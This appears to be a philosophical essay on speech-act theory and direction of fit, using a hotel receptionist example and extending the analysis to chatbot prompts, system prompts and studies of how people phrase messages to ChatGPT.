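In Searle and Vanderveken's notation, the content of a promise is that the speaker acts to bring something about. The receptionist did nothing to keep the room free, and he would have sold it if the computer had worked. So the content of his promise was false and the promise was unsatisfied, although the guest lost nothing. The content would have been true if it were only that the room stays free until six.

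Now suppose he forgets the promise but keeps the room empty until six because a plumber is coming to look at the shower. He does hold the room, but not because he promised to. Searle and Vanderveken say that in such cases the speaker hasn't kept his promise in the full sense. In their example, someone promises to visit you on Wednesday, forgets, and then turns up that day to borrow money. Likewise, someone who was going to leave the room anyway doesn't strictly obey an order to leave it. They conclude that an order or promise is fully satisfied only if the agent acts because of it, whereas a statement is true no matter what made it true.

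They argue that a person who only ever did what he was told in this accidental way couldn't be called obedient. That seems right about obedience as a character trait, but it is less clear that any individual order was unsatisfied. If a guest asks for her bags at ten and the porter was going to bring them at ten anyway, she gets what she asked for, and there is no mismatch for anyone to correct.

Searle and Vanderveken answer this by putting the extra requirement into the content. The content of an order would then be that the hearer does something *by way of obeying the order*, and the porter's action wouldn't match it. But this conflicts with their claim that "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content. If the order's content includes obeying it, the prediction has a different content, since it can come true however the hearer comes to leave.

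An order can cause someone to do what was ordered without being obeyed. Suppose the manager shouts "Drop that bag!" and the porter, who doesn't catch the words, drops it because the noise startles him. Elsewhere in the book, Searle and Vanderveken say that directives give the hearer a reason to act. So the most natural reading of "because of the order" is that the hearer acts for the reason the order gave him.

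They leave this requirement out of their formal theory because including it would make the theory much more complicated. Instead, they count a promise as kept if the speaker does what he promised, whatever his reason. The plumber case then counts as a kept promise, but the computer-fault case still doesn't, because the receptionist never held the room.

The simplified sense is enough if we only want to know whether the promised or ordered action took place, but we need the full sense to know whether the words helped guide it.

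### From four directions of fit to five points

Searle found his five classes by comparing examples, which leaves open whether there could be a sixth. Searle and Vanderveken argue that there couldn't, because the point of an act always relates its content to the world, and the four directions of fit are the only ways to do this. When the world has to change to fit the words, either the speaker or the hearer has to change it, since only they have a role in every conversation. World-to-word fit thus has two points, the commissive for the speaker and the directive for the hearer. The other three directions have one each, which makes five.

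The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's doubt about the "null" direction of expressives matters more here than it did for sorting. The entry compares a null direction to a third truth value besides true and false, which isn't the same as having no truth value. It is hard to see what we learn about thanking someone by saying it has a null direction rather than no direction. The argument depends on the distinction, because if expressives have no direction, the three remaining directions yield only four points.

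I think the best reply is that Searle and Vanderveken don't mean the null direction as a special kind of fit. They also call it "empty", and at one point they say that expressives have no direction of fit. The argument still works if it counts four possible answers to whether the words or the world must match the other, including "neither". But we can't infer from "neither" what such acts are for. "Good morning" has no direction of fit either, and it isn't obvious which attitude it expresses. Searle and Vanderveken also need to claim that the point of every act without a direction of fit is to express an attitude, and this doesn't follow from counting directions.

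Searle and Vanderveken explain why an apology has no direction of fit even though attitudes often have one. A receptionist who is sorry about the wait believes that the guest waited and wishes that she hadn't. The belief and the wish each have a direction of fit, but the point of apologising is to express the regret, not the belief or the wish. "If only John would come!" is harder to explain because it directly expresses a desire, and the world is supposed to fit our desires. They treat it as an exception that still has no direction of fit, because the speaker isn't trying to bring John there. Classifying it this way also lets them avoid a sixth class for wishes that neither the speaker nor the hearer has to fulfil.

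Another objection in the encyclopedia is that direction of fit is too coarse. Asserting that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and conjecturing it both have the word-to-world fit, and both are satisfied if the black hole is there. But we can reply "How do you know?" to the assertion and not to the conjecture. The argument assumes that each possibility yields only one point, and here two rather different acts share one.

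Searle and Vanderveken can reply that the two acts have the same point and differ in strength. The encyclopedia says this reply labels the difference without explaining it. That isn't entirely fair, since Searle and Vanderveken also say that all assertives presuppose some grounds for the content, and that stronger ones require better grounds. Guesses are more of a problem for them because, according to the encyclopedia, we can't demand any reason from someone who is only guessing. If so, either an ordinary guess is always defective, or the grounds it requires can be none at all.

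A proposal such as "Let's meet in the lobby at six" requires both the speaker and the hearer to act. This needn't be a sixth illocutionary point, because Searle and Vanderveken allow one utterance to have several points, and the proposal could be both a directive and a commissive. But this reply works only if we already accept their list. They call their argument a "rationale" for there being exactly five points. It shows how the five classes fit together but doesn't rule out a sixth.

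### Four utterances at the desk

Suppose the human receptionist says lines (5), (6), (8) and (9) on a day when things go wrong. In this hotel, a booking counts as confirmed only when the manager tells the guest so, and the receptionist is not the manager. We take (8) as his attempt to confirm the booking himself, so it fails. If he was only reporting that somebody had confirmed it, he did perform an assertive, but it was false.

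| Utterance | What happened | Performed? | Defective? | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A double room costs 140 euros including tax." (5) | He made up the price, but it is correct. | yes | yes, he had no grounds for it | yes, it is true |
| "I will hold the room until six." (6) | He meant it and was able to do it, but sold the room at four for a higher price. | yes | no | no, he broke his promise |
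| "Your booking is confirmed." (8) | He had no authority to confirm it. | no | there is no act to be defective | there is no act to satisfy |
| "Sorry for the wait." (9) | The guest had not waited. | yes | yes, he presupposed a wait | the question doesn't arise |

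## What gives an utterance its direction of fit

A receptionist who makes up a price has still made a statement, and he has to correct it if it doesn't match the price list. Searle and Vanderveken's definitions give every assertive a word-to-world direction of fit (↓), so we need to know what makes his utterance an assertive. *Speech Acts: The Contemporary Theoretical Landscape* (Harris, Fogal and Moss, 2018) illustrates the problem with the sentence "He should be here by now". A speaker can use it to state something about a missing guest (↓), to send someone to fetch him (world-to-word, ↑), or to deliver a line in a play, where it doesn't have to match anything.

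Philosophers have looked for the source of an utterance's direction of fit in the speaker's mind, in what the speaker becomes answerable for, in the history of the sentence form, and in the act of predication.

### The speaker's mind

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle argues that speech gets its direction of fit from attitudes. Beliefs, desires and intentions all have what philosophers call intentionality, which means that they are about something. According to a 1984 review of the book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, Searle holds that the content of such an attitude determines its conditions of satisfaction, while its "psychological mode", such as belief or desire, determines its direction of fit. The belief that breakfast starts at seven and the desire that it start at seven therefore have the same content but opposite directions of fit.

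Suppose a receptionist tells a guest, "Breakfast starts at seven." On Searle's account, he intends to produce those sounds, and this intention is satisfied if it causes him to produce them. He also intends the sounds to have their own condition of satisfaction, that breakfast starts at seven, and a word-to-world direction of fit. A trainee who repeats the sentence to practise her English also intends to make the sounds, but she doesn't intend them to be true or false of anything.

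*The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes from the University of Western Ontario, gives this analysis for "It is raining" and describes meaning as the imposition of conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction. In the receptionist's case, producing the sounds satisfies his intention to speak. He also gives those sounds a further condition of satisfaction, and whether it is met depends on when breakfast starts.

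That further condition comes from the attitude he expresses. He expresses a belief, so his sentence has to match the world as a belief does. A guest who says "Bring my bags up at ten" expresses a desire, so the porter's actions have to match her sentence. In the 1975 taxonomy, Searle had said that direction of fit follows from the point of the act. In the 1983 theory, he tried to explain why acts with those points have the fit they do. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998), the conditions of satisfaction of speech acts derive from those of the corresponding psychological states.

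Searle calls the intentionality of a belief intrinsic and that of a sentence derived. The sounds in a sentence about breakfast are vibrations in the air, and they are about breakfast only because people use them that way, whereas the receptionist's belief is about breakfast regardless of how anyone interprets it. A movement can also have derived intentionality. If a porter agrees with a taxi driver that a raised arm will mean the guest is ready, his arm movement can then be mistaken, unlike an ordinary one. Searle thinks we can define what speakers mean entirely in terms of states such as beliefs, which aren't themselves linguistic.

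Paul Grice also explained meaning through intentions, but he focused on the effect a speaker intends to have on a hearer. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019) defends a view of this kind. On this view, to assert something is to intend to get the hearer to believe it, partly by revealing that intention, and to request something is to intend to get the hearer to form an intention to do it. This suggests that an utterance might get its direction of fit from the state it is meant to produce in the hearer, since beliefs have to match the world and the world has to match intentions.

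That works for statements and requests but not for promises. Harris says that a promise is meant to give the hearer a belief about the speaker's intentions. If its fit came from the hearer's belief, a promise would have word-to-world fit, like a report. A follower of Grice would have to say that the fit comes from the speaker's intention, which the promise makes public. So even on this approach, at least some acts must get their fit from the speaker's attitude.

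### What the speaker becomes answerable for

Austin looked to social convention rather than the mind, holding that every speech act requires an accepted procedure with an accepted effect, as a wedding does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports P. F. Strawson's objection that people can entreat someone without following any procedure for entreating. Harris, Fogal and Moss add that we can assert things and ask questions across international borders, while marrying or testifying in court depends on particular institutions.

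The conventions of language are a better candidate than ceremonies, because statements and requests are found wherever there is language. But these conventions are not enough to determine an utterance's direction of fit. In English, "I will hold the room until six" can be a forecast or a promise, and these have opposite directions of fit.

Later philosophers kept Austin's idea that speech acts are public but replaced his procedures with responsibilities. William Alston held that a speaker performs a speech act by taking responsibility for certain conditions, which means making himself liable to blame if they don't hold. A receptionist who says the lift is working can be blamed if it isn't. A guest who asks him to repair the lift can be blamed if there is no lift that needs repair, but not if the lift doesn't get repaired.

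According to Harris, Fogal and Moss, Robert Brandom holds that someone who asserts something entitles others to draw conclusions from it and commits himself to justifying it. John MacFarlane adds a commitment to retract the assertion if it turns out to be untrue. The possibility of retraction is some evidence for this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can take back a claim, and with the hearer's permission a promise, but we can't take back a punch or a burp. Taking back a claim doesn't change the fact that we made it, so it must cancel something that the claim left in force.

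Direction of fit then depends on what people are answerable for. Someone who makes a statement is answerable for things already being as he says, and someone who makes a forecast is answerable for their turning out that way. Someone who makes a promise is answerable for making them turn out that way. Orders are harder to explain in these terms, because if the porter ignores the manager's order, the mistake isn't the manager's.

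In 2019, Bart Geurts offered a unified treatment based on commitments, which Harris describes in order to criticise. For Geurts, a commitment is a relation between two people and a proposition, in which *a* is committed to *b* to act consistently with *p*. The commitment is telic if *p* is a goal and atelic if it isn't. Assertions create atelic commitments. Promises create telic commitments whose goal is for the speaker to do something, and directives create telic commitments whose goal is for the hearer to do something. Geurts holds that commitments are relations between people and not psychological states, so someone can be committed to something without realising it.

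When the receptionist says "I will hold the room until six", he has an atelic commitment to the guest that he will hold the room if he is making a forecast, and a telic commitment with the same content if he is making a promise. The distinction between telic and atelic therefore separates the two directions of fit, and Harris complains that Geurts doesn't explain it well enough.

A commitment can be about the future actions of the people involved without being telic. Harris imagines someone telling an addiction counsellor, "I am going to use drugs again. How can I stop myself?" The speaker is predicting his own action, not promising it, so being about future actions can't be what makes a commitment telic. Geurts also can't define a telic commitment as one the speaker intends to fulfil, because that would make his account depend on psychology again. He replies that goals needn't be psychological,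 because we attribute goals to bees, bats and bacteria. Harris answers that bacteria have goals only in the sense that their activities have biological functions. If that is the sense Geurts wants, he needs a theory of what speech acts are for, and commitment alone doesn't explain the direction of fit.

Harris also argues that assertions and directives create different kinds of commitment. It is fine to say, "Arrive on time. If you don't, come in quietly through the back door." But it is odd to say that the seventh decimal place of π is 7, and that if it isn't, it is 8. According to Harris, we can have backup plans but not backup beliefs. He thinks promises behave like assertions here, since "I promise to finish by the 20th" doesn't go well with "If I don't, I'll finish by the 21st." If he is right, the contrast doesn't match direction of fit, because promises have the same fit as directives.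 But some promises do seem to allow a backup. A receptionist can naturally say, "I promise to hold the room. If anything goes wrong, I'll find you another."

Harris accepts that speech acts create commitments, but he thinks intentions explain them. Suppose two people are baking a cake together, and one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to cream it herself first. Her instruction leads him to form a plan that she knows will clash with hers. He can blame her because they both intended to coordinate their baking. On this account, her commitment comes from their shared intention and the ordinary requirements of acting together.

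In most conversations, the two approaches give the same result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty, "I'll feed the cat." He both expresses an intention and makes a commitment. To compare the approaches, we need cases where a speaker does one without the other.

Misunderstandings are one such case. In an example from Harris, a speaker describes the local bylaws by saying, "You mustn't park here," and the hearer takes it as a command. If the speaker's intention determines the act, she made a statement that he misunderstood. On Geurts's account, there is no speech act until the hearer accepts the commitment, so it is unclear whether she stated anything. Harris's description seems better, because if parking there is legal, what she said was false even though the hearer took it as an order.

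### What sentence forms are for

Ruth Millikan explains speech acts by their proper functions, which are the effects that have kept people producing them. According to Harris, Fogal and Moss, she holds that one function of the indicative mood is to make hearers believe what the sentence describes, and one function of the imperative is to make them do what it describes. This could explain direction of fit. Hearers would stop believing indicative sentences if those sentences were hardly ever true, so indicatives survive because they match the world often enough, while imperatives survive because hearers often enough make the world match them. An individual sentence can fail to have these effects and still have its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the characteristic aim of a type of speech act to the function of wings, since some creatures have wings but cannot fly.

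This account doesn't require a speaker to have complicated thoughts about a hearer's mind, and it extends to simple animal signals. Millikan thinks some of these signals both describe a situation and direct a response, and she calls them "pushmi-pullyu representations". But "I will hold the room until six" is in the indicative whether it is a forecast or a promise, so the function of the mood doesn't determine which it is. Harris, Fogal and Moss also object that people constantly communicate in new ways, which have no history of earlier successes. New sentences may inherit functions from their parts, which would partly answer this objection, but that is less plausible for a hint that nobody has given before. Harris notes that Millikan herself lets speakers' intentions determine the functions of indirect and nonliteral speech acts.

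### Predication

All three approaches are compatible with Searle's F(p), in which a neutral content gets its direction of fit from the force. Peter Hanks rejects this view in *Propositional Content* (2015), arguing that no content is neutral. When a speaker states that a guest will leave the room, he argues, the speaker predicates leaving of her, and that act can already be correct or mistaken. When the speaker orders her to leave, the speaker combines the same person and property in a different way, which calls for her to act. For Hanks, then, "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have different contents, each with its own direction of fit, whereas Searle and Vanderveken treat them as one content with two forces.

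His reason is that he doesn't see how a neutral content could be true or false. If someone merely thinks of the guest and of leaving, without taking a position on whether she will leave, they haven't yet done anything that could be a mistake. Savas Tsohatzidis objects to neutral content on different grounds. In *Truth, Force, and Knowledge in Language* (2020), he uses yes-no questions to argue that no viable notion of content stays the same across different kinds of speech act.

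We often use a sentence without asserting it, which is a difficulty for Hanks. A receptionist who says "If the guest in room 12 leaves early, we can clean it" hasn't asserted that the guest will leave early. Hanks replies that the speaker does predicate leaving early of the guest, but the word "if" cancels the predication, so it doesn't count as an assertion. But the "if" clause must still contribute something to the whole sentence, and what remains after the cancellation looks much like the neutral content he rejected.

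Even if Hanks is right that direction of fit belongs to an utterance's content rather than to a separate force, he hasn't fully explained what gives a particular utterance the content it has. When the manager says "You will leave the room", she may be predicating something of the guest or ordering him out. Her intentions and the conventions under which she speaks are the obvious candidates for what determines which she is doing.

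### The argument from insincerity

A receptionist who knows that room 12 is free tells a guest, "We have no rooms left." When she finds out, she can accuse him of telling her something false, and he can't put that right by giving room 12 to someone else. His statement has word-to-world fit even though he lacks the belief that was supposed to provide it, so a statement's fit can't come from a belief the speaker actually has. Similarly, a promise's fit can't come from an intention the speaker actually has, because someone who never intended to keep a promise still breaks it by doing nothing.

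The argument doesn't affect Grice's approach in the same way, because the liar does intend the guest to believe him. Nor does it refute Searle, who says that the liar expresses a belief without having it. In Searle's 1983 theory, the liar also intends his words to be true only if there are no rooms left. Without this intention, he would not be telling the lie he wants to tell. The intention gives his words the same truth conditions as the belief he lacks.

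This is a good reply, but it depends on what "expressing" a belief means. If our only reason for saying that the liar expresses a belief is that he is making a statement, then the kind of act explains the attitude, not the other way round.

Tsohatzidis denies that speech acts have to express these attitudes. Searle had relied on the oddity of stating something and denying that one believes it. Tsohatzidis explains the oddity more simply, by pointing out that people who want to deceive don't usually announce it. If he is right, such sentences should sound fine when nobody could suspect a deception, and he thinks they do. In one of his examples, a speaker says he doesn't believe he has a virus, but asserts that he has it because all the experts agree. In his example for directives, a speaker says he doesn't want the hearer to do a dirty job, but requests it because the country needs it and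 nobody else can do it.

The request is the less convincing of the two examples, because the speaker doesn't like the idea of the hearer doing the job but in another sense plainly wants it done. The virus example is better. The speaker has told us that he doesn't believe he has the virus, yet his assertion that he has it would be false if he didn't. If he does assert it, the assertion has its direction of fit without expressing a belief. One could reply that he is only putting the experts' view on record, and that it would still be odd for him to say, "I don't believe I have the virus, but I have it."

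Accounts of expressing an attitude differ on whether the speaker has to be able to have it. Harris, Fogal and Moss report that for Wayne Davis, to express a thought is to give strong but not conclusive evidence that one has it. A liar can give misleading evidence of a belief, and so could a speaker who was incapable of the belief, if the audience didn't know about the incapacity. But Davis's account makes expression depend too much on the audience. If the guest knows that the receptionist lies about everything, his words give her little evidence of what he believes, yet they are still false if there is a free room.

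Other philosophers explain expression causally. On the simplest version, a sentence expresses a belief only if the belief causes it, so a liar doesn't express the belief and Searle's reply fails. A third group holds that some behaviour has the function of expressing certain thoughts. A liar's sentence could then keep that function even though the liar lacks the belief, and the speaker wouldn't need to be capable of the belief as long as the behaviour had the right history.

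Tsohatzidis describes Searle as holding that speakers present themselves as having the attitude they express. This fits lies well, but presenting oneself as believing something is close to making oneself answerable for it. If expressing an attitude is only presenting oneself as having it, Searle's account of direction of fit becomes more like Brandom's.

Requiring a speaker to be able to hold the belief he expresses seems too strong, at least for human speakers. Suppose a patient has a delusion that makes him unable to believe that the woman visiting him is his wife. He wants to go home, so he tells the doctor, "She is my wife." His statement is true, although he intended it as a lie and couldn't have believed it. But he has many other beliefs, and he knows what it would be for his words to be true. Since every human liar is like him in this respect, we can't tell from human lies whether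 a speaker with no beliefs or intentions at all could express a belief or an intention.

### Five cases

We can compare the four accounts using utterances that have an unusual connection to a speaker's beliefs. The first is the receptionist's lie, "We have no rooms left." An actor speaks the same line in a play about a hotel. A spokesperson for the hotel reads out "The kitchen passed its last inspection", which she privately doubts. At the station, a computer assembles recorded phrases into "The next train from platform two is the 10.15 to Leeds." A sign on the hotel's front door reads "Wet paint".

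| Utterance | Speaker's mind (Searle) | Commitment | Function | Predication (Hanks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | ↓, from the belief he expresses | ↓, he is answerable for its truth | ↓, from the indicative form | ↓, he predicates aloud what he doesn't believe |
| Actor's line | none, he only pretends to state it | none, nobody can hold him to it | the form is made for ↓, but he isn't using it for that | none, the stage cancels the predication |
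| Spokesperson's statement | ↓, if she means it as a statement for the hotel | ↓, the hotel is answerable | ↓, from the indicative form | ↓, she predicates on the hotel's behalf |
| Station announcement | ↓, derived from whoever set up the system | ↓, the railway is answerable | ↓, from the indicative form | ↓ by its type, though nobody predicates it of this train |
| "Wet paint" sign | ↓, derived from whoever put it up | ↓, the hotel is answerable | ↓ and perhaps ↑, since it also keeps people away | ↓, from whoever put it up |

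The accounts mostly assign the same direction of fit in these cases, so we can't tell from the cases alone which account is right. The accounts differ on where the fit comes from, which matters once we change the cases slightly.

Searle treats fiction as pretended assertion. The London Review of Books' review *Expression and Meaning* says he distinguishes it from metaphor, in which a speaker means something other than what he literally says. Donald Davidson imagined an actor playing a scene in which he has to shout "Fire!" During the scene, a real fire breaks out in the theatre. The actor now shouts in earnest, but the audience admires it as acting. On Searle's account, he has stated that there is a fire, and his statement is true. If a speech act requires the audience to accept a commitment, he has only tried to make a statement. It seems more natural to say that he warned them and they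 didn't understand. Davidson used the case to show that no conventional sign could guarantee that a speaker is in earnest, since an actor could use that sign too.

**The spokesperson.** If the kitchen failed its inspection, the spokesperson's statement is false, whatever she believes. The commitment account explains this easily, because the hotel made the statement through her and has to correct it. Searle has to say whose belief she expresses. It isn't obviously hers, since everyone knows she is reading out a prepared text, and a hotel may not have beliefs. He could say that she expresses the management's belief, but the managers may all doubt the statement too, or each may think that somebody else has checked it. He can still appeal to her intention to produce words that count as the hotel's statement, which preserves a role for the mind. But her words count as the hotel's statement largely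 because of the arrangement that lets her speak for it.

A station computer announces that the next train is the 10.15 to Leeds, using phrases that a woman may have recorded ten years ago. She never said anything about today's train. The computer uses the timetable and the signals to choose the phrases, so perhaps nobody has believed that *this* train is the 10.15 to Leeds. If it goes to York, the announcement is still false. Searle can trace the announcement's direction of fit to the engineers, who intended whatever the system played to count as a statement about the next train. They need only a general intention, much as someone can adopt a code before knowing which messages people will send in it. But this explanation means giving up the idea that each statement gets its direction of fit from somebody's belief with the same content.

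The announcement causes a different problem for Hanks, because nobody predicates going to Leeds of the train when the loudspeaker plays the sentence. He can say that the sentence belongs to a type of act with word-to-world fit. But the trainee practising her English produces a sentence of the same type, and she isn't wrong if breakfast starts at eight. To explain why the announcement is wrong and her sentence isn't, we have to mention the engineers' intentions, the railway's responsibility or the purpose of the system.

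A painter hangs a "Wet Paint" sign on a hotel door on Monday and forgets about it. By Thursday the paint is dry and the sign is wrong. The painter's beliefs on Thursday are irrelevant, because he isn't thinking about the door. Searle can appeal to the painter's intention on Monday that the sign describe the paint for as long as it hangs there. On the commitment account, the hotel left the sign up and remains answerable for it. Both explanations work, and neither requires a belief to accompany the words when they have to match the world.

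Suppose instead that the wind carries the sign off a freshly painted bench and leaves it leaning against a dry door. A guest reads it, forms a false belief about the door, and goes round to the back, but nobody told her anything about the door. On Searle's account, the sign makes no statement about the door because nobody intended it to. The commitment account has the same result, although the hotel might be to blame for not fastening the sign. A functional account could hold that signs of this type describe whatever they are attached to or leaning against, which would make this one false, or that the sign has its normal function only when somebody has placed it. The second version seems right, but it again relies on the person who put up the sign, at least as part of the process that gives such signs their function.

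## Classifying prompts

Most messages to chatbots seem to be requests of some kind, so they should have the world-to-word direction of fit (↑). Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, checked this on 2,000 English messages to ChatGPT, half from 2023 and half from 2025, taken from conversations that users had made public through a share link. They first labelled a small set by hand to settle their criteria. One language model then labelled the whole collection, another went over the collection again, and finally the researchers checked the labels themselves.

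They counted 97.7% of the 2023 messages and 98.4% of the 2025 messages as directives. The rest were greetings, thanks and sign-offs such as "I'll see you later", which they call phatic and compare to Searle's expressives.

These figures don't show that users rarely state anything, because the scheme had only two types of message, directive and phatic, and no place for a plain assertive or a declaration. It also gave each message only one type. If a guest describes her travel plans in nine sentences and asks for a room in the tenth, the whole message counts as a directive.

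People may also choose to share unusual conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by drawing one message at random from each of about 1.1 million conversations. An automated classifier put 49% of the messages under "asking" and 40% under "doing", which covers requests to produce something or perform a task. The remaining 11% expressed views or feelings without seeking information or action. If "asking" and "doing" messages both count as directives, 89% of the messages are directives. Some of the other 11% are probably assertives, since expressing a view often means claiming that something is so.

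### Requests without imperatives

The directives vary much more in form than in purpose. The table gives each form's share of all directives, calculated from Šekrst and Karlić's counts. The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few messages combine a question with an imperative.

| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | 34.1% | 28.0% |
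| Question seeking information | "Who wrote this song" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question seeking a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Material with no instruction | the lyrics of a song | 3.9% | 7.6% |

Nobody in either year used a form that names the act it performs, such as "I ask you to translate the song". Just over a quarter of the directives in 2025 were imperatives, so anyone who looked only for imperatives would miss most directives.

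The largest change was in the share of task requests that didn't name the action, which rose 14.9 percentage points, from 37.1% to 52.0%. "Translate the text below" names the action, while with "Here is the song" the model has to infer it from the previous turn. Later turns can rely on earlier ones, but the increase was still 12.2 points when Šekrst and Karlić counted only opening messages.

They suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. But the number of people using ChatGPT grew greatly between the two years, and the study doesn't show whether individuals changed their habits or different people were writing. They didn't calculate how often independent annotators agreed on the labels. They found the opposite tendencies in a preliminary sample from online forums about prompting, so the shift may not apply to people who treat prompting as a craft.

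Messages with no instruction are a problem for any account that looks for direction of fit in the sentence. Suppose a user pastes in the lyrics of a love song that includes the line "I will wait for you". She is not promising to wait for anyone. If her previous message was "Translate what I send you into French", she is requesting a translation, and the request is met only if she receives one. That request has a direction of fit, but the lyrics don't express it.

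### "I need a double room"

Like "I need this song translated", line (3) of the hotel example, "I need a double room for 12 May", is an assertive used as an indirect request. If the guest has misread her calendar and is travelling on the 13th, her statement is false, but a booking for the 12th still gives her what she asked for.

She didn't name an action, so it is less clear what she asked for. She may want the hotel to book a room, hold one for a few hours, or just tell her whether one is free. If she only wanted to know whether one was free, the tool call that books the room (7) goes beyond her request. The line has the ↑ direction on all three readings, so we can know an utterance's direction of fit without knowing precisely what would satisfy it.

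People usually work this out from context. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether models can do the same with questions. It gave them a description of a situation and five interpretations of what the speaker meant. On 400 difficult cases, the best of twelve models chose the majority's preferred interpretation 67% of the time, while individual people averaged 88%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, since Arai and Ren picked many of these cases because models and people disagreed about them.

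One of the errors changes the direction of fit. A parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People interpreted this as a request to lower the volume, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music. An apology has no direction of fit, so on that reading the parent isn't asking anyone to change the volume.

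### The hotel's standing orders

"Never quote a price without tax" (2) is a directive. If the model tells a guest that a room costs "130 euros plus tax", the reply is at fault, not the rule. The manager wrote it once, and the software puts it at the start of every conversation, so it works rather like a permanent notice in a staff room. The model fulfils the rule only if every price it quotes includes tax.

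By Searle and Vanderveken's formal definition, the order not to quote prices without tax is satisfied on a day when nobody asks about prices, because the model quoted none without tax. By contrast, if no guest asked, the receptionist neither obeyed nor disobeyed the order "If a guest asks the price, include the tax". The manager would probably be equally content with either wording.

"You are the booking assistant of the Harbour Hotel" (1) is harder to classify. It is in the indicative, and we could read it as a description of the model (↓), an order to play a part (↑), or a declaration that gives the model its job (↕).

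Suppose a developer tests a system prompt that calls the model a hotel's booking assistant before the hotel has agreed to buy anything. As a description, the prompt is false, because the model isn't the hotel's assistant. The developer can't make it true by saying it either, because she has no authority to appoint the hotel's assistants. But she has no reason to correct the prompt, because she wants the model to answer as a booking assistant would, and it can do that without being the hotel's assistant. The same is true of "You are a lighthouse keeper in 1890", which nobody could make true by declaring it.

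Suppose the hotel has put the system on its website, and the model answers a guest's request for a room with a poem about the sea. If the line is a description, it is still true, because the hotel does use this system for bookings. If it is a declaration, it still succeeded in making the model the hotel's assistant, though the assistant is bad at the job. Only reading the line as an order explains why the poem goes against it.

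Another weakness of the declaration reading is that the hotel gives the model its role by connecting it to the website and the booking system, not through a line that guests may never see. If the manager deletes the line but leaves the system on the website under the heading "Booking assistant", guests are still dealing with the hotel's booking assistant, but they no longer are if she takes the system offline and keeps the line.

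A defender of the declaration reading could compare the line to a move in a children's game. A child who says "You're the shopkeeper" makes her friend the shopkeeper within the game, and she needs no authority from a real shop to do so. This accounts for the laptop and the lighthouse keeper. But if the friend wanders off to climb a tree, he is still the shopkeeper in the game, and she still hasn't got what she wanted. Explaining what is missing requires reading the line as an order.

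Line (1) is therefore best read as a directive, !↑W(the model answers as the hotel's booking assistant). On the live website, it may also be a true assertive. Similarly, a manager might tell a temporary worker "You're on the front desk today" both to inform him and to get him to go there.

### Facts and worked examples

System prompts often contain information as well as instructions. Suppose the manager adds the line "Check-out is at eleven", which is an assertive. If the hotel has moved check-out to ten, the line is wrong and she has to change it. Until she does, the model will probably tell guests that check-out is at eleven. Those replies will match the prompt but still be false, because their truth depends on the hotel's actual rule.

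According to *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014), a robot should respond to a directive by performing the action and to an assertive by updating its model of the situation. The manager who states the check-out time presumably also wants the assistant to tell guests who ask, so her statement is also an indirect directive. If the assistant never tells them, the information is still correct, but the assistant has disregarded her implied instruction.

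"Assume that check-out is at eleven" is different, even though it contains the same information. A developer might write it to test the system before she knows the hotel's rules. The line isn't wrong if check-out is at ten, because she only told the model what to assume.

Prompts may also contain worked examples. Šekrst and Karlić describe a prompt that gives two labelled film reviews, then a third with its label left blank. The first review, "Stunning visuals, weak script", is labelled "mixed". The user wants the model to fill in the missing label in the same way.

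The labels look like claims about the reviews, and someone who accidentally labelled a glowing review "negative" would want to correct the label. But the labels also set the standard for the missing one. Another critic might consider a review negative overall if it says the script is weak. By labelling this one "mixed", the user has decided how to treat such cases in her project, which is close to defining a term. Her labels could then be both assertives and declarations about how she is using the words. The whole prompt is a directive, since the user doesn't get what she wanted unless the model supplies the third label.

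Other examples only show the form an answer should take. The hotel's system prompt might contain the sample reply "A single room costs 90 euros including tax", which the manager invented to show that prices should include tax. If single rooms really cost 110 euros, the sample isn't a false statement, because she displayed the sentence without asserting it. But if the model copies it into a reply to a guest, the guest gets the wrong price.

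### Giving orders or operating a machine

So far we have treated prompts as directives, but it isn't obvious that anyone can give an order to a program. Searle and Vanderveken assume that a hearer understands what the speaker says. If language models don't understand anything, a user who types "Translate the song" may be doing something more like pressing a button.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions as determining which function the model carries out, and data as the input to that function. One might describe setting a washing machine and then putting in the clothes in a similar way. Someone who does this is operating the machine rather than giving it an order, so if it doesn't run, it is broken, not disobedient.

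The account Harris defends, on which a request is meant to give the hearer an intention, also lends some support to this view. A user who is certain that the model can't form intentions can't seriously intend it to form one. He can intend the translation to appear on his screen, but a person who starts a washing machine also intends to get clean clothes, without making a request.

Prompts differ from button presses because they work through their ordinary meaning. An engineer can build a lamp that goes out when someone says "Lights off", but he could just as easily have made it respond to "banana". A ChatGPT user hasn't learned a list of such signals. She can phrase a request for a translation in a way nobody has before, and correct a wrong result by writing "No, I meant the second verse". Whatever happens inside the program, she chooses her words much as she would for a human translator.

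The corpus study gives evidence for both views. Šekrst and Karlić found that the share of directives with polite or conversational touches, such as "please" and "hello", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%, which they take as a sign that users treat the system as an instrument. But they also found that users increasingly left the system to work out what they wanted, which people don't do with an instrument such as a washing machine. Dropping "please" is also weak evidence that users see the system as an instrument, since people often drop it with colleagues they know well.

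We can identify a prompt's direction of fit without settling whether a model understands orders. When a man writes himself a shopping list, his purchases have to match the list even though it has no hearer. Similarly, "Translate the song" can require a translation even if there is nobody at the other end to understand it. Whether we should call the prompt an order or a request at all does depend on having a suitable hearer. Someone who insists that only a being with understanding can receive a request could say instead that users express wishes and the software is built to fulfil them, but the direction of fit would be the same.

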